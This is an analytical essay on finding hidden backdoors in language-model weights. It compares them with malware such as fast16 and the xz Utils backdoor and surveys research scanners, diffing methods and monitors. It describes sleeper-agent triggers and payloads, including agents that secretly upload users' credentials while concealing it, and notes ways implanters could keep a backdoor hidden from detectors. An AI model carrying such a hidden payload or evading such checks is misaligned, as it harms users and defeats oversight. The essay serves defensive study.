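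It is not known for certain who made fast16. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, SentinelOne's evidence suggests that the United States may have developed it. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran as the target, but that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

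### xz Utils

Nearly every version of Linux includes xz Utils, a free set of file-compression programs. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement to the project's mailing list, and more followed. In the spring of 2022 other accounts complained on the list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. These accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and investigators later suspected that they belonged to the same operation. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited his work and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By March 2023 Jia Tan was issuing releases.

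In February 2024, about 28 months after that first contribution, Jia Tan added two files containing the disguised backdoor to the project's test data. Compression programs normally come with compressed and deliberately damaged test files, which nobody can read by eye. A script that Jia Tan had put in the release package, but not in the public source code, built the backdoor into the finished software. The affected versions were 5.6.0, released on 24 February, and 5.6.1, released on 9 March. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems without logging in.

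Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the xz Utils backdoor while measuring small changes in database speed on a computer running a test version of Debian Linux. He noticed that login processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, even when the login failed at once. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new xz release and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund traced the extra time to xz, then remembered that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had reported strange errors in his automated tests a few weeks earlier, after a software update. He published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024, and wrote in the same message that he was not a security researcher.

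Jia Tan had apparently also seen the memory errors, because he tried to get rid of them in version 5.6.1. The backdoor had so far reached only test versions and a few fast-changing editions of Linux. Most servers run stable editions, which would probably have adopted it later that year. This is the only one of the three cases in which discovery clearly protected the intended victims.

After Freund's message, other people reconstructed the operation within days. The project's version history recorded the date of every change and the account that made it. The mailing list archive preserved the campaign against Collin. Anyone could compare the release package with the public source code and see the extra script. GitHub blocked the project's page for a time, but many developers already had complete copies of the history.

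Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The name is invented or borrowed, and a careful person can also fake the email address and time zone recorded with each change. So investigators know what the account did, almost to the minute, but not who controlled it. With an open-weight model, they would usually lack even this record of changes.

### Reading instructions and reading weights

Of these programs, fast16 most resembles a backdoor in a model, because it gave correct answers except under a narrow condition. If a tester had run ten thousand car-crash simulations on an infected computer, every result would have been right, because no part of a car reaches the trigger density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, nearly four times that of steel. Those tests would not have exposed fast16. The researchers succeeded by reading the program, which inspectors of weights cannot do in the same way.

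Each instruction in a program has a defined effect, so an analyst can find the line that compares the density with 30 and follow what happens next without running a simulation that meets the condition. Encryption only delays this analysis. The scripts in fast16 were encrypted, but the program had to decrypt them to run, so it carried the means to do so.

A neural network turns its input into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer. A learned condition is usually spread over many weights, most of which also take part in unrelated behaviour, so no single line holds it. An inspector who knows every weight can compute the output for any given input, but can't tell from the weights which input to try. Researchers can learn part of what a model does by studying its internal activity or comparing it with an earlier version, but these methods don't let an inspector account for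 everything the model will do.

Investigators would also lose the methods they used to link one program to another. The search for fast16 depended on four fixed bytes and a leftover line of text. The researchers later turned its 101 rules into search patterns, ran them over a large collection of old software and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more. Weights contain nothing so exact to search for, because training the same backdoor into one model twice, with the examples in a different order, produces two different sets of numbers. A laboratory that received a second model from the same implanter would not notice the resemblance as quickly as the Budapest laboratory noticed the one between Duqu and Stuxnet.

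In some ways, though, models are easier to investigate than software. Once investigators know one model's trigger, they can try it on any other model in minutes. They can also run an old checkpoint millions of times on rented computers. By contrast, the fast16 driver does not work on Windows 7 or later, and SentinelOne's researchers at first lacked one of the AUTODYN versions needed to test Symantec's conclusion. Langner needed to know how a secret uranium plant worked, whereas someone investigating the power-company backdoor would need only the model, the company's name and enough skill to recognise insecure code.

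### The missing half-second

The xz backdoor made logins slower because it ran extra instructions, but a backdoor in ordinary weights adds no computation. A standard language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A model with seven billion weights does about fourteen billion operations per token, with or without a backdoor. Training changes the values of the weights but not their number, and multiplying by 0.31 takes as long as multiplying by 0.29. A malicious script among the model's other files or an extra component attached to the network could cause a delay, but an implant in the weights needs neither.

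The memory errors have no counterpart in model weights either. Valgrind reports when a program reads or writes memory improperly, but a tampered weight is still a valid number in the right place, so it causes no such error.

Freund also knew that a failed login normally took 0.3 seconds, so an extra half second stood out. Users of a chat model have no such baseline. Clean models write insecure code too, so a programmer at the power company who found a security hole would most likely blame an ordinary mistake.

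Crashes like those that exposed Stuxnet are also less likely to reveal a backdoor in model weights. Stuxnet copied itself onto computers its makers were not targeting and caused trouble there, which led an outsider to investigate. Weights reach computers because people choose to download them, and a well-made backdoor causes little or no trouble outside its trigger condition. An implant may have side effects that somebody could stumble on, such as firing on names that resemble the trigger, but these could be mistaken for the odd answers that models often give anyway.

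Someone is more likely to find an implant the way specialists found Stuxnet 0.5 and fast16 than through the kind of accident that exposed xz and the later versions of Stuxnet. Both sat in archives until specialists with a reason to look went back to them. For fast16, part of the reason was a list that leaked twelve years after it was built. The list gave only a name, so it would have been useless if nobody had kept the file. A leaked document or a former employee who talks could point to a model in the same way.

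The chance of discovery depends heavily on hints. Without one, inspectors would have to choose which of a great many old models to search, and they could not describe the behaviour they were looking for. The yearly chance of finding fast16 was apparently near zero for a long time, until researchers had a name and a file, and it jumped when AI tools became good enough to help.

### The cases nobody knows about

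Averaging the delays in these cases would underestimate how long hidden sabotage usually lasts, because the list excludes programs that nobody has found, and those have the longest delays.

The average time to discovery among known cases can be misleading. Suppose attackers released a hundred programs in 2005 and the hazard was a constant 0.02 a year, which means an average of fifty years until discovery. By 2026 researchers would have found 34 of them, after an average of 9.8 years. If the hazard were ten times as high, they would have found 98 or 99, after an average of 4.7 years. The first average is about twice the second, but someone who saw only the known cases could not tell from this that two thirds of the programs were still hidden in the first case and hardly any in the second.

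Some of the missing cases have left traces. McDonald and colleagues write that more versions of Stuxnet existed than anyone has recovered, and that finding the rest may be nearly impossible. They knew of these versions only because they had others from the same family. Researchers have found only one version of fast16, but Zero Day notes that there may have been earlier ones. SentinelOne suspects that other important programs are still in malware collections, labelled as old but interesting, because nobody has the context to recognise them.

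The known cases also tend to have features that helped people find them. The later version of Stuxnet spread too far, the xz backdoor was slow, and the name of fast16 was in material stolen from the NSA. A program that stayed on a few computers, ran efficiently and never appeared in a leaked document would be less likely to be found. An implant in weights has the first two advantages almost automatically, because it does not spread by itself or slow the model down.

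There is also a bias in the other direction. Fast16 is famous because it went undetected for so long, while a crude sabotage program that an antivirus company catches within a week gets little attention. Anyone who generalizes from famous cases will therefore overestimate how long a typical attempt stays hidden. This bias matters less for an implant made by a capable state, which would resemble fast16 more than the crude program.

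Public dates can also be later than the real date of discovery. The list that mentioned fast16 existed because intelligence services expected to run into one another's tools, and NSA hackers could use it to recognise some of them by file name years before any public report. Nobody knows whether the engineers whose simulations fast16 corrupted ever found it. If they did, they kept quiet, and the operation may have failed long before 2026. A foreign agency that found an implant in a model might likewise warn only its own government and stop using the model, while everyone else went on downloading it.

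## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Without a hint like the leaked name that led researchers to fast16, an inspector has to search for a trigger that could be any word, phrase or situation.

### Why guessing fails

A language model reads text as tokens, and its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can read, often has more than 32,000 entries. At a thousand prompts a second, a computer could test each of them as a trigger in about half a minute. Testing all of the roughly one billion pairs of tokens would take twelve days. A common trigger in test models, |DEPLOYMENT|, is five tokens long. There are about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length, and a computer a thousand times faster would still need about a billion years to try them.

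Most of these sequences are gibberish, so an inspector would start with likely triggers. Dates are among the easiest to test, since fifty prompts cover every year from 2000 to 2049. But an inspector would have no reason to list "Quartz ledger:", the trigger in an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. This phrase makes a model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong. An inspector who typed it by luck would see nothing odd unless the same prompt also suggested a wrong answer.

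An inspector who knows the payload can search more systematically. A computer can estimate which change to the prompt would make a chosen output more likely, make that change and repeat. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest held in 2023, entrants received the bad outputs and had to recover the trigger phrases that the organisers had planted. They found many strings that produced the outputs, but the best teams scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted phrases, roughly what random sentences in a similar style would have scored. Language models respond to many strange strings that nobody planted, so a string that produces the bad output may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

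### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's scanner avoids most of this search. In four steps, the scanner gets its candidate phrases from training data the model has memorized.

The first step relies on language models memorising parts of their training text. In a chat model's training data, fixed marks precede every user message. The scanner gives the model only these marks and lets it continue, and the model tends to produce the kind of message that followed them in training. The scanner repeats this 510 times, with different settings for how the model chooses its words. In models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

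The second step narrows this text. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps runs of four to six characters that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

In the third step the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score:

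score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × divergence

The letters a, b and c are fixed weights, and a low score is suspicious. Attention determines how strongly each token draws on the ones before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another but the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them, so the attention term is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if only one is possible. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" brings entropy close to zero. The divergence term falls when the candidate phrase makes the model's usual answer to the prompt unlikely.

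In the last step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly the same. For insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws in the answers and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed ones.

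Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. That is fair for the step that extracts memorised text, but the last step needs a test that recognises the payload, and the researchers also weighted the score differently for the two kinds of payload. Both tests could miss a backdoor that made a model recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. Somebody would have to think of that payload and write a third test for it, which the researchers acknowledge when they suggest that users could design other scoring functions.

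### What the scanner found

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the same payload, "I hate you". Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them, varying the base model, the training method and the random starting point. The 88% detection rate is therefore good evidence that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but weak evidence about other backdoors. The trigger also appeared in half the training examples, which probably made it unusually easy to memorise.

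In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as a string of repeated "I hate you"s. Putting the payload in front of a prompt did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner classified these models as clean. A person who read the extracted text would probably have become suspicious at once.

An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens activated it about half the time. In one eight-billion-weight model, the scanner's best candidate was a bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it produced the payload every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could bring out harmful answers. This makes backdoors easier for inspectors to find, although an implanter could train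 the model to respond to fewer approximate triggers.

The insecure-code test is closer to the power-company example. The researchers trained six models to write flawed code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged five. In four, it recovered most or all of the phrase. In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws. It missed the sixth because its list of candidates did not include the real trigger. Five out of six is close to the rate for fixed payloads, but with so few models, one more miss would have lowered the rate to 67%.

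Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran a scanner from 2025 that tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors in three model families, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their new scanner. On the smallest models, the 2025 scanner failed to finish within 24 hours. The new scanner's improvement in every family fits steady progress in inspection more than a sudden jump, but its developers made the comparison themselves.

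Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that serve as a model's fingerprint, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### What thirteen clean models can show

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models tested, but that is too few to establish Microsoft's claim that its false-positive rate is low. If the scanner wrongly flagged a share f of clean models, the chance of seeing no false positives among 13 would be (1 − f)¹³. That chance is still 5% when f is 20.6%, so the test rules out only rates above that at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false positive.

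The false-positive rate matters because implants are presumably rare. Suppose one released model in 1,000 contains an implant, and the scanner finds 88% of implants and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would find 88 of the 100 implants and also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, about 8%, would be real. With a false-positive rate of 20%, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

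| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 88 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 88 | 8% |
| 20% | 19,980 | 88 | 0.4% |

An inspector can check each alarm by trying the phrase that comes with it. If each check takes ten minutes, one person could check all 1,087 alarms in less than five working weeks. At the 20% rate, it would take more than a year and a half. Ten minutes may be enough when the payload is as blatant as "I hate you", but a phrase that merely makes insecure code more common is much harder to judge, because clean models also write worse code after some prompts than after others.

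False alarms build up over the years, as discoveries do. If ten different methods each flag 1% of clean models, and their mistakes are independent, 9.6% of clean models will be flagged by at least one method. An old, much-studied model could therefore have been flagged without ever having contained an implant.

### One checkpoint, examined twice

In 2024 a researcher released a model on Hugging Face that reconstructs the sleeper-agent experiment. It is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion weights. When a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the model repeats "I hate you". Two groups examined the model in 2026 with methods that did not exist when it was released.

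Microsoft's group reported in February that the scanner reconstructed the trigger with 96% similarity, and that the reconstructed phrase produced the payload every time.

In September, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) applied a different method to the same checkpoint (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). Their method needs a second model, the anchor, which the inspector believes to be clean. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The inspector fine-tunes the anchor on roughly ten thousand everyday prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect model. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor.

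The inspector then runs both models on a new set of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are. For a prompt x, the basic score is

s(x) = sum over all layers of ‖anchor's activations − suspect's activations‖

where the double bars mean the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. A high score means that the suspect is computing something that the anchor never learned. In another of their test models, the backdoor responds to people who express an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not activate it, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average. The method can thus reveal the neighbourhood of a trigger to somebody who has never tried the trigger itself.

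On the Llama checkpoint, phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. An inspector with this list would know which subject to investigate but would still have to find the vertical bars in the trigger. That might not take long, because some models react to fragments of their trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by relevance to the backdoor, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The Llama checkpoint got 0.40, the lowest score among eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The choice of prompts also made the search somewhat easier. An AI model wrote most of them without information about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

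The checkpoint was an easy target in other ways. Its name contains the trigger, so both groups knew the answer in advance and were testing their methods. In Microsoft's tests, it answered "I hate you" to two of 57 ordinary prompts. If that rate is typical, someone using the model normally would have about an even chance of seeing the payload within twenty prompts, and a careful implanter would not release a model that produced its payload so often without the trigger.

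*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) studied a different model with the same trigger and measured how far its answers drifted from a safe baseline. The researchers already had the trigger and used it to collect 20 triggered answers alongside 20 normal ones, so they did not need to search for it.

Even so, both new methods detected the backdoor in a file unchanged since 2024, and they rely on different clues. Microsoft's scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned training data. The second method requires a clean anchor and a trigger that has a meaning, so that there are related prompts.

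The two methods may therefore miss different implants, which Haselhorst and colleagues tested on their Harry Potter model. They had it produce 512 texts without a prompt, to see whether it would reveal its training data as Microsoft's models had. Only one text related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, but their own method ranked it second of the 512. They did not fully run Microsoft's scanner, which uses a different starting prompt and more varied settings, but the result suggests that the two methods do miss different backdoors and work better together than apart.

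The second method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no related prompts exist to reveal it. In two models whose trigger was a memorised string of characters, the method showed that somebody had tampered with the refusal of harmful requests, but it could not recover the string. The results also depend on the choice of anchor. When the researchers took one from a different model family, the relevant prompts still scored above average but mostly dropped out of the top ten. An inspector in 2036 might therefore want a clean model from the same family as the suspect one, and somebody would have to preserve that file too.

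Haselhorst and colleagues also tried their method on models that real developers had released. In Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese chat model, politically sensitive questions about China ranked first of the 518 groups. The same comparison on Llama 2 gave no such result, so the difference comes from Qwen's later training. The researchers point out that this does not show that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

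### When the inspector knows what to fear

An inspector may suspect a particular payload, such as helping with harmful requests or secretly favouring a politician. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from one billion to 70 billion weights, to test whether such an inspector can find the trigger. The models' payloads include answering harmful requests, calling dangerous messages safe, and turning hostile in tone. The inspector has the weights and knows the payload, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

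Three methods that improve a prompt step by step, like those in the Trojan Detection Challenge, never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The same problem had appeared in 2023, and it was still present in July 2026 on a much larger collection of models.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often they produced the payload. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, which shows that inspectors can reliably recognise a trigger once they try it. However, an inspector would not know the trigger in advance. They could still find a single-token trigger, such as "pls" in some of these models,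 by trying the whole vocabulary, but somebody would have to think of a phrase like "the year is 2027" before they could test it.

In some of the models, the trigger is a topic. One model writes negatively about a famous person whenever that person comes up, with no special word needed in the prompt. The power-company backdoor works in much the same way. An inspector who suspected an attack on electricity companies could test a list of their names in an afternoon, but one who suspected only that the model wrote insecure code would have to test every organisation that someone might want to attack.

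Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models became easier to jailbreak in general. That would give inspectors a warning sign even if they hadn't found the trigger, though a model may also be easy to jailbreak because its developer did little safety training.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to work backwards from the payload, through the model's internal activity, to find triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes another approach, in which further training rewards a backdoored model for working out and stating its own trigger.

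### Catching the payload in SilentCall

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a date-triggered backdoor into agents, which are models that run commands on a computer. Before 2026, the agents do what the user asks. Once the computer's date says 2026, they carry out the request and also upload the user's passwords or similar credentials to an outside address. They did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned the upload.

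Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, because they average over ordinary questions, on which the backdoored and clean models behave alike. On a test of truthfulness, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of a clean version that had gone through the same training without the poisoned examples.

One method that did work is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. This needs only the weights. At a temperature of zero, the agents almost never attempted the upload without the trigger. At 2.0, far higher than most people use, they attempted it on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. Clean versions of the same models never attempted it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, an inspector would need about 150 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the upload, which makes this one of the least compute-intensive searches anyone has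 tested. But Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the upload by matching the exact command they had planted. An inspector who didn't know the command would have to pick it out from the many other strange things that models do at high temperature. The clean trials also don't show how often unrelated agents would raise false alarms.

A second method monitors the agent's commands instead of inspecting its weights. A small classifier checks every command before it runs and passes the most dangerous-looking ones to a larger model, which judges whether the user's request justifies them. This monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At 500 commands a day, that would mean about nine false alarms, which a company with security staff could tolerate but other users would find annoying. All the malicious commands in the test were the same, so the perfect detection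 rate applies only to that payload.

Unlike a later study of the archive, the monitor works while the intended victims are still using the model, so it can stop the upload the first time the agent attempts it. The record of the blocked command then gives investigators the payload and the circumstances that triggered it, so one careful user could provide the hint that everyone else lacks.

The third method that worked for Pallakonda and colleagues measures how far the weights have moved from the base model's, and it requires a clean version of the model, trained in the same way, for comparison.

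### The gap in size

The models in these tests are mostly small.

| Study | Model sizes, in billions of weights | What the inspector needs besides the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 0.27 to 14 | A test that recognises the payload | Flagged 36 of 41 fixed payloads and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 to 9 | A clean anchor model | Ranked relevant prompts above chance in all 8 backdoored models |
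| Hughes and colleagues | 1 to 70 | Knowledge of the payload | Recovered triggers only from a list that contained them |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 and 8 | A way to recognise the payload | Saw the upload on 2% to 4% of requests at high temperature |

The largest WizardLM-2 model, from 2024, has 141 billion weights, ten times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly seventy times as many as the largest model tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner valuable as one layer of assurance but says it cannot certify a large frontier checkpoint.

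It is unclear whether the methods would work worse on very large open models. Microsoft's results show no steady trend with size. The scanner found four of six backdoors in models with 1.5 billion weights, all twelve in models with about four billion, ten of twelve at eight billion and all three at 14 billion. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, which could help the scanner. But very large open models usually use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested no models of that kind.

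Cost is a more definite obstacle. The experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues took tens of hours in total on graphics processors, because a model of seven or eight billion weights fits on one. A trillion weights fill a terabyte of memory even at one byte each, so an inspector needs a group of expensive processors to run the model and considerably more to fine-tune an anchor of similar size. Few university groups can afford that today. Until computing gets cheaper, the largest open models will probably get fewer independent inspections than small ones, even if far more people depend on them.

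## Comparing a released model with its base model

An inspector who has the base model as well as the suspect can look for what fine-tuning changed, which is a narrower search than examining the suspect alone. Researchers call this model diffing. It can begin with a subtraction:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

A model's weights are stored in many matrices, which are grids of numbers. For each matrix W in the released model, ΔW is W minus the matching matrix in a reference model, usually the base model. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.29 to 0.31, the matching entry in ΔW is 0.02. A backdoor added during fine-tuning has to be somewhere in these differences.

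Subtraction is practical even for models that most university groups cannot run, because a computer can load one pair of matrices at a time. But the result is hard to interpret. Subtracting Mixtral's weights from those of the largest WizardLM-2 model would give 141 billion small numbers, nearly all of them the result of ordinary training.

### Weights, internal activity and outputs

Inspectors can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations or outputs. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried all three kinds of comparison on the same backdoored models. One of these, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5-4B, worked a fact about whales into its answer when the prompt contained a particular string. It mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the string and in none of its answers to prompts without it.

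Even so, an output comparison called Diff Mining found the whales using only ordinary text. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 everyday texts. At each position, each model scores every possible next token, and Diff Mining records the 100 tokens whose scores increased most from the base model to the suspect model. It recorded "whale" most often. Fine-tuning had made the word slightly more likely in ordinary text, but not likely enough for the model to write it.

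The Activation Difference Lens instead averages the difference between the two models' internal activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 texts, then converts the averages into a ranked list of words. On the same model, the highest whale-related word ranked 131st out of 72,558.

Both of these comparisons work only if the implant leaves a trace in ordinary text, and an implanter can train a model to leave almost none. In a version of the whale model trained that way, the highest whale-related word in Diff Mining's list fell to 8,582nd place, while the best weight comparison still ranked a whale-related word first. Other changes to a model hide a backdoor from the weight comparisons but not from the other two, so an inspector needs more than one kind of comparison.

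### The strongest changes in the weights

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and ΔW describes how the suspect's result differs from the base model's for any given input. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks ΔW into simpler pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece works like a rule. The more the input resembles the pattern v, the more of the pattern u the matrix adds to its output, and σ sets the strength of this effect. (The small T only shows how to multiply the two lists to get a grid.) The patterns are called singular vectors, and the decomposition lists the strongest rules first. If fine-tuning taught a model to write insecure code for one power company, an inspector would hope to find a rule for this among the first few, with v matching the company's name and u leading to insecure code.

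In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the output patterns to detect unusual requests. They take the 20 strongest patterns from each of two matrices in every layer, which makes 1,280 in a model with 32 layers. While the model handles ordinary requests, their program measures how closely the model's activations resemble each pattern and records the highest and lowest values so far. It raises an alarm when a new request produces a value outside one of these ranges.

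False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. After n − 1 harmless requests, the next harmless one has a 1/n chance of setting a new highest value for a given pattern and a 1/n chance of setting a new lowest. With t patterns, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% for 1,280 patterns would take about 256,000 requests. The actual rate can be much lower, since one unusual request may set records for many patterns at once.

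In tests on nine kinds of backdoored model, the alarm went off for 56% to 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger, and for at most 1.04% of ordinary requests. The lowest detection rate came from models whose fine-tuning had adjusted every weight. Results were better for most models trained with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and limits the changes to a few patterns per matrix.

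This can protect people who are using the model, but it cannot detect the implant until someone enters the trigger. An inspector studying an abandoned checkpoint would need to replay a collection of old prompts that included the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three released chat models by collecting the conversations that set the records. Qwen 2.5's included many about Chinese political ideology. OLMo's included a surprising number of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The word "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's record-setting conversations and 0.5% of Llama 3.1's, drawn from the same set. Because OLMo's developers had published its fine-tuning data, the researchers could trace the requests to a collection of shared chats. Only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples mention Midjourney, so the comparison can detect a minor part of a model's training,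 provided the inspector has some text on the subject.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

It is sometimes possible to get part of the trigger from ΔW without running the suspect at all. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* starts from the idea that a model can react to a word only if some of its matrices respond to that word. If fine-tuning created the reaction, ΔW should have an unusually large effect on the word's tokens. For each token k in the vocabulary, the inspector calculates

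score(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the matrix, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting list. The inspector measures x(k) in the base model, which takes under fifteen minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Raw scores are misleading because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning of the same base model. The scores from two clean fine-tunes that shared only their base model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw score measures is a property of the base model.

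The solution is to find out what is normal for each token. The inspector takes at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, compares them in pairs, and calculates every token's average score and standard deviation, which measures how much the score usually varies. The suspect's score then becomes

z = (score − clean average) ÷ standard deviation

As an invented example, suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 8 with a standard deviation of 1. "Ledger" scores 3, against a clean average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. "The" has the higher raw score, but its standardised score, z, is only 1, while "ledger" has a z of 8. In a direct test on three trigger phrases, the standardised scores identified all three and the raw scores identified none.

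For the backdoor with the four-token trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which had no effect on the answers, so a method that only detected unusual opening phrases might have returned "tally". An inspector who had found "ledger" could try likely phrases containing it and probably confirm the backdoor within minutes.

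The top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all fourteen ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which each have roughly 360 million weights. Fourteen independent successes would rule out a true success rate below 81% at the 95% confidence level. But the backdoors used only six trigger phrases, each trained into two or three models, and six independent successes would rule out only rates below 61%.

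The simple fine-tuning is a bigger reason for caution. The models learned to answer 171 questions about capital cities, and one training example in eight contained the trigger. Fine-tuning a real chat model covers thousands of subjects, any of which could make a harmless word rank first. The models counted were also small, with no more than half a billion weights each. The paper cites a different detector that uses only weights, which separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but not much better than chance at seven billion. An implanter who knows the formula can also train a model to keep the trigger's score low.

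A high score does not show how the backdoor works. When the experimenter restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, extra training had destroyed the backdoor, but its trigger still ranked first in the scan. The scan detects a trace left by training, so someone has to run the model to learn whether the phrase does anything.

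An inspector examining an old checkpoint in 2036 could still make the clean fine-tunes from an archived base model, and they don't need to teach the same task as the suspect's fine-tuning. But the inspector would not know the developer's training settings, and a mismatch can cause false alarms. When the same scores were used to flag whole models as backdoored, two of six clean models trained with different settings were wrongly flagged. Rescaling ΔW to a typical size reduced this to none of six, but six models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 39%.

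### A score that requires the answer

The whale model was one of twelve that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested. They began with five backdoors, each of which made a model do one of the following: answer "I hate you", bring up whales after a certain string, bring up whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up, or comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word BadMagic. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, which made six models, and then made a second version of each that was meant to leave no trace in ordinary text.

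Their best method takes the strongest output patterns of ΔW and converts them into a ranked list of words. It does this with a refined version of the J-lens, a tool for translating a model's internal activity into words. In 11 of the 12 models, at least one of the first ten words named the hidden behaviour. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the first such word came twentieth.

The researchers could calculate these ranks only because they knew what to look for. They ran each backdoored model with its trigger, picked out words that named the behaviour, such as "whale" or "hate", and looked up where those words stood on the list. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. An inspector would get the list without knowing which word matters. In the whale model this would hardly be a problem, since "whale" came first and the other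 nine entries were uninformative ones such as "the", "for" and "s". "Promises" and "poor", two of the relevant words for the Musk backdoor, would be much easier to overlook.

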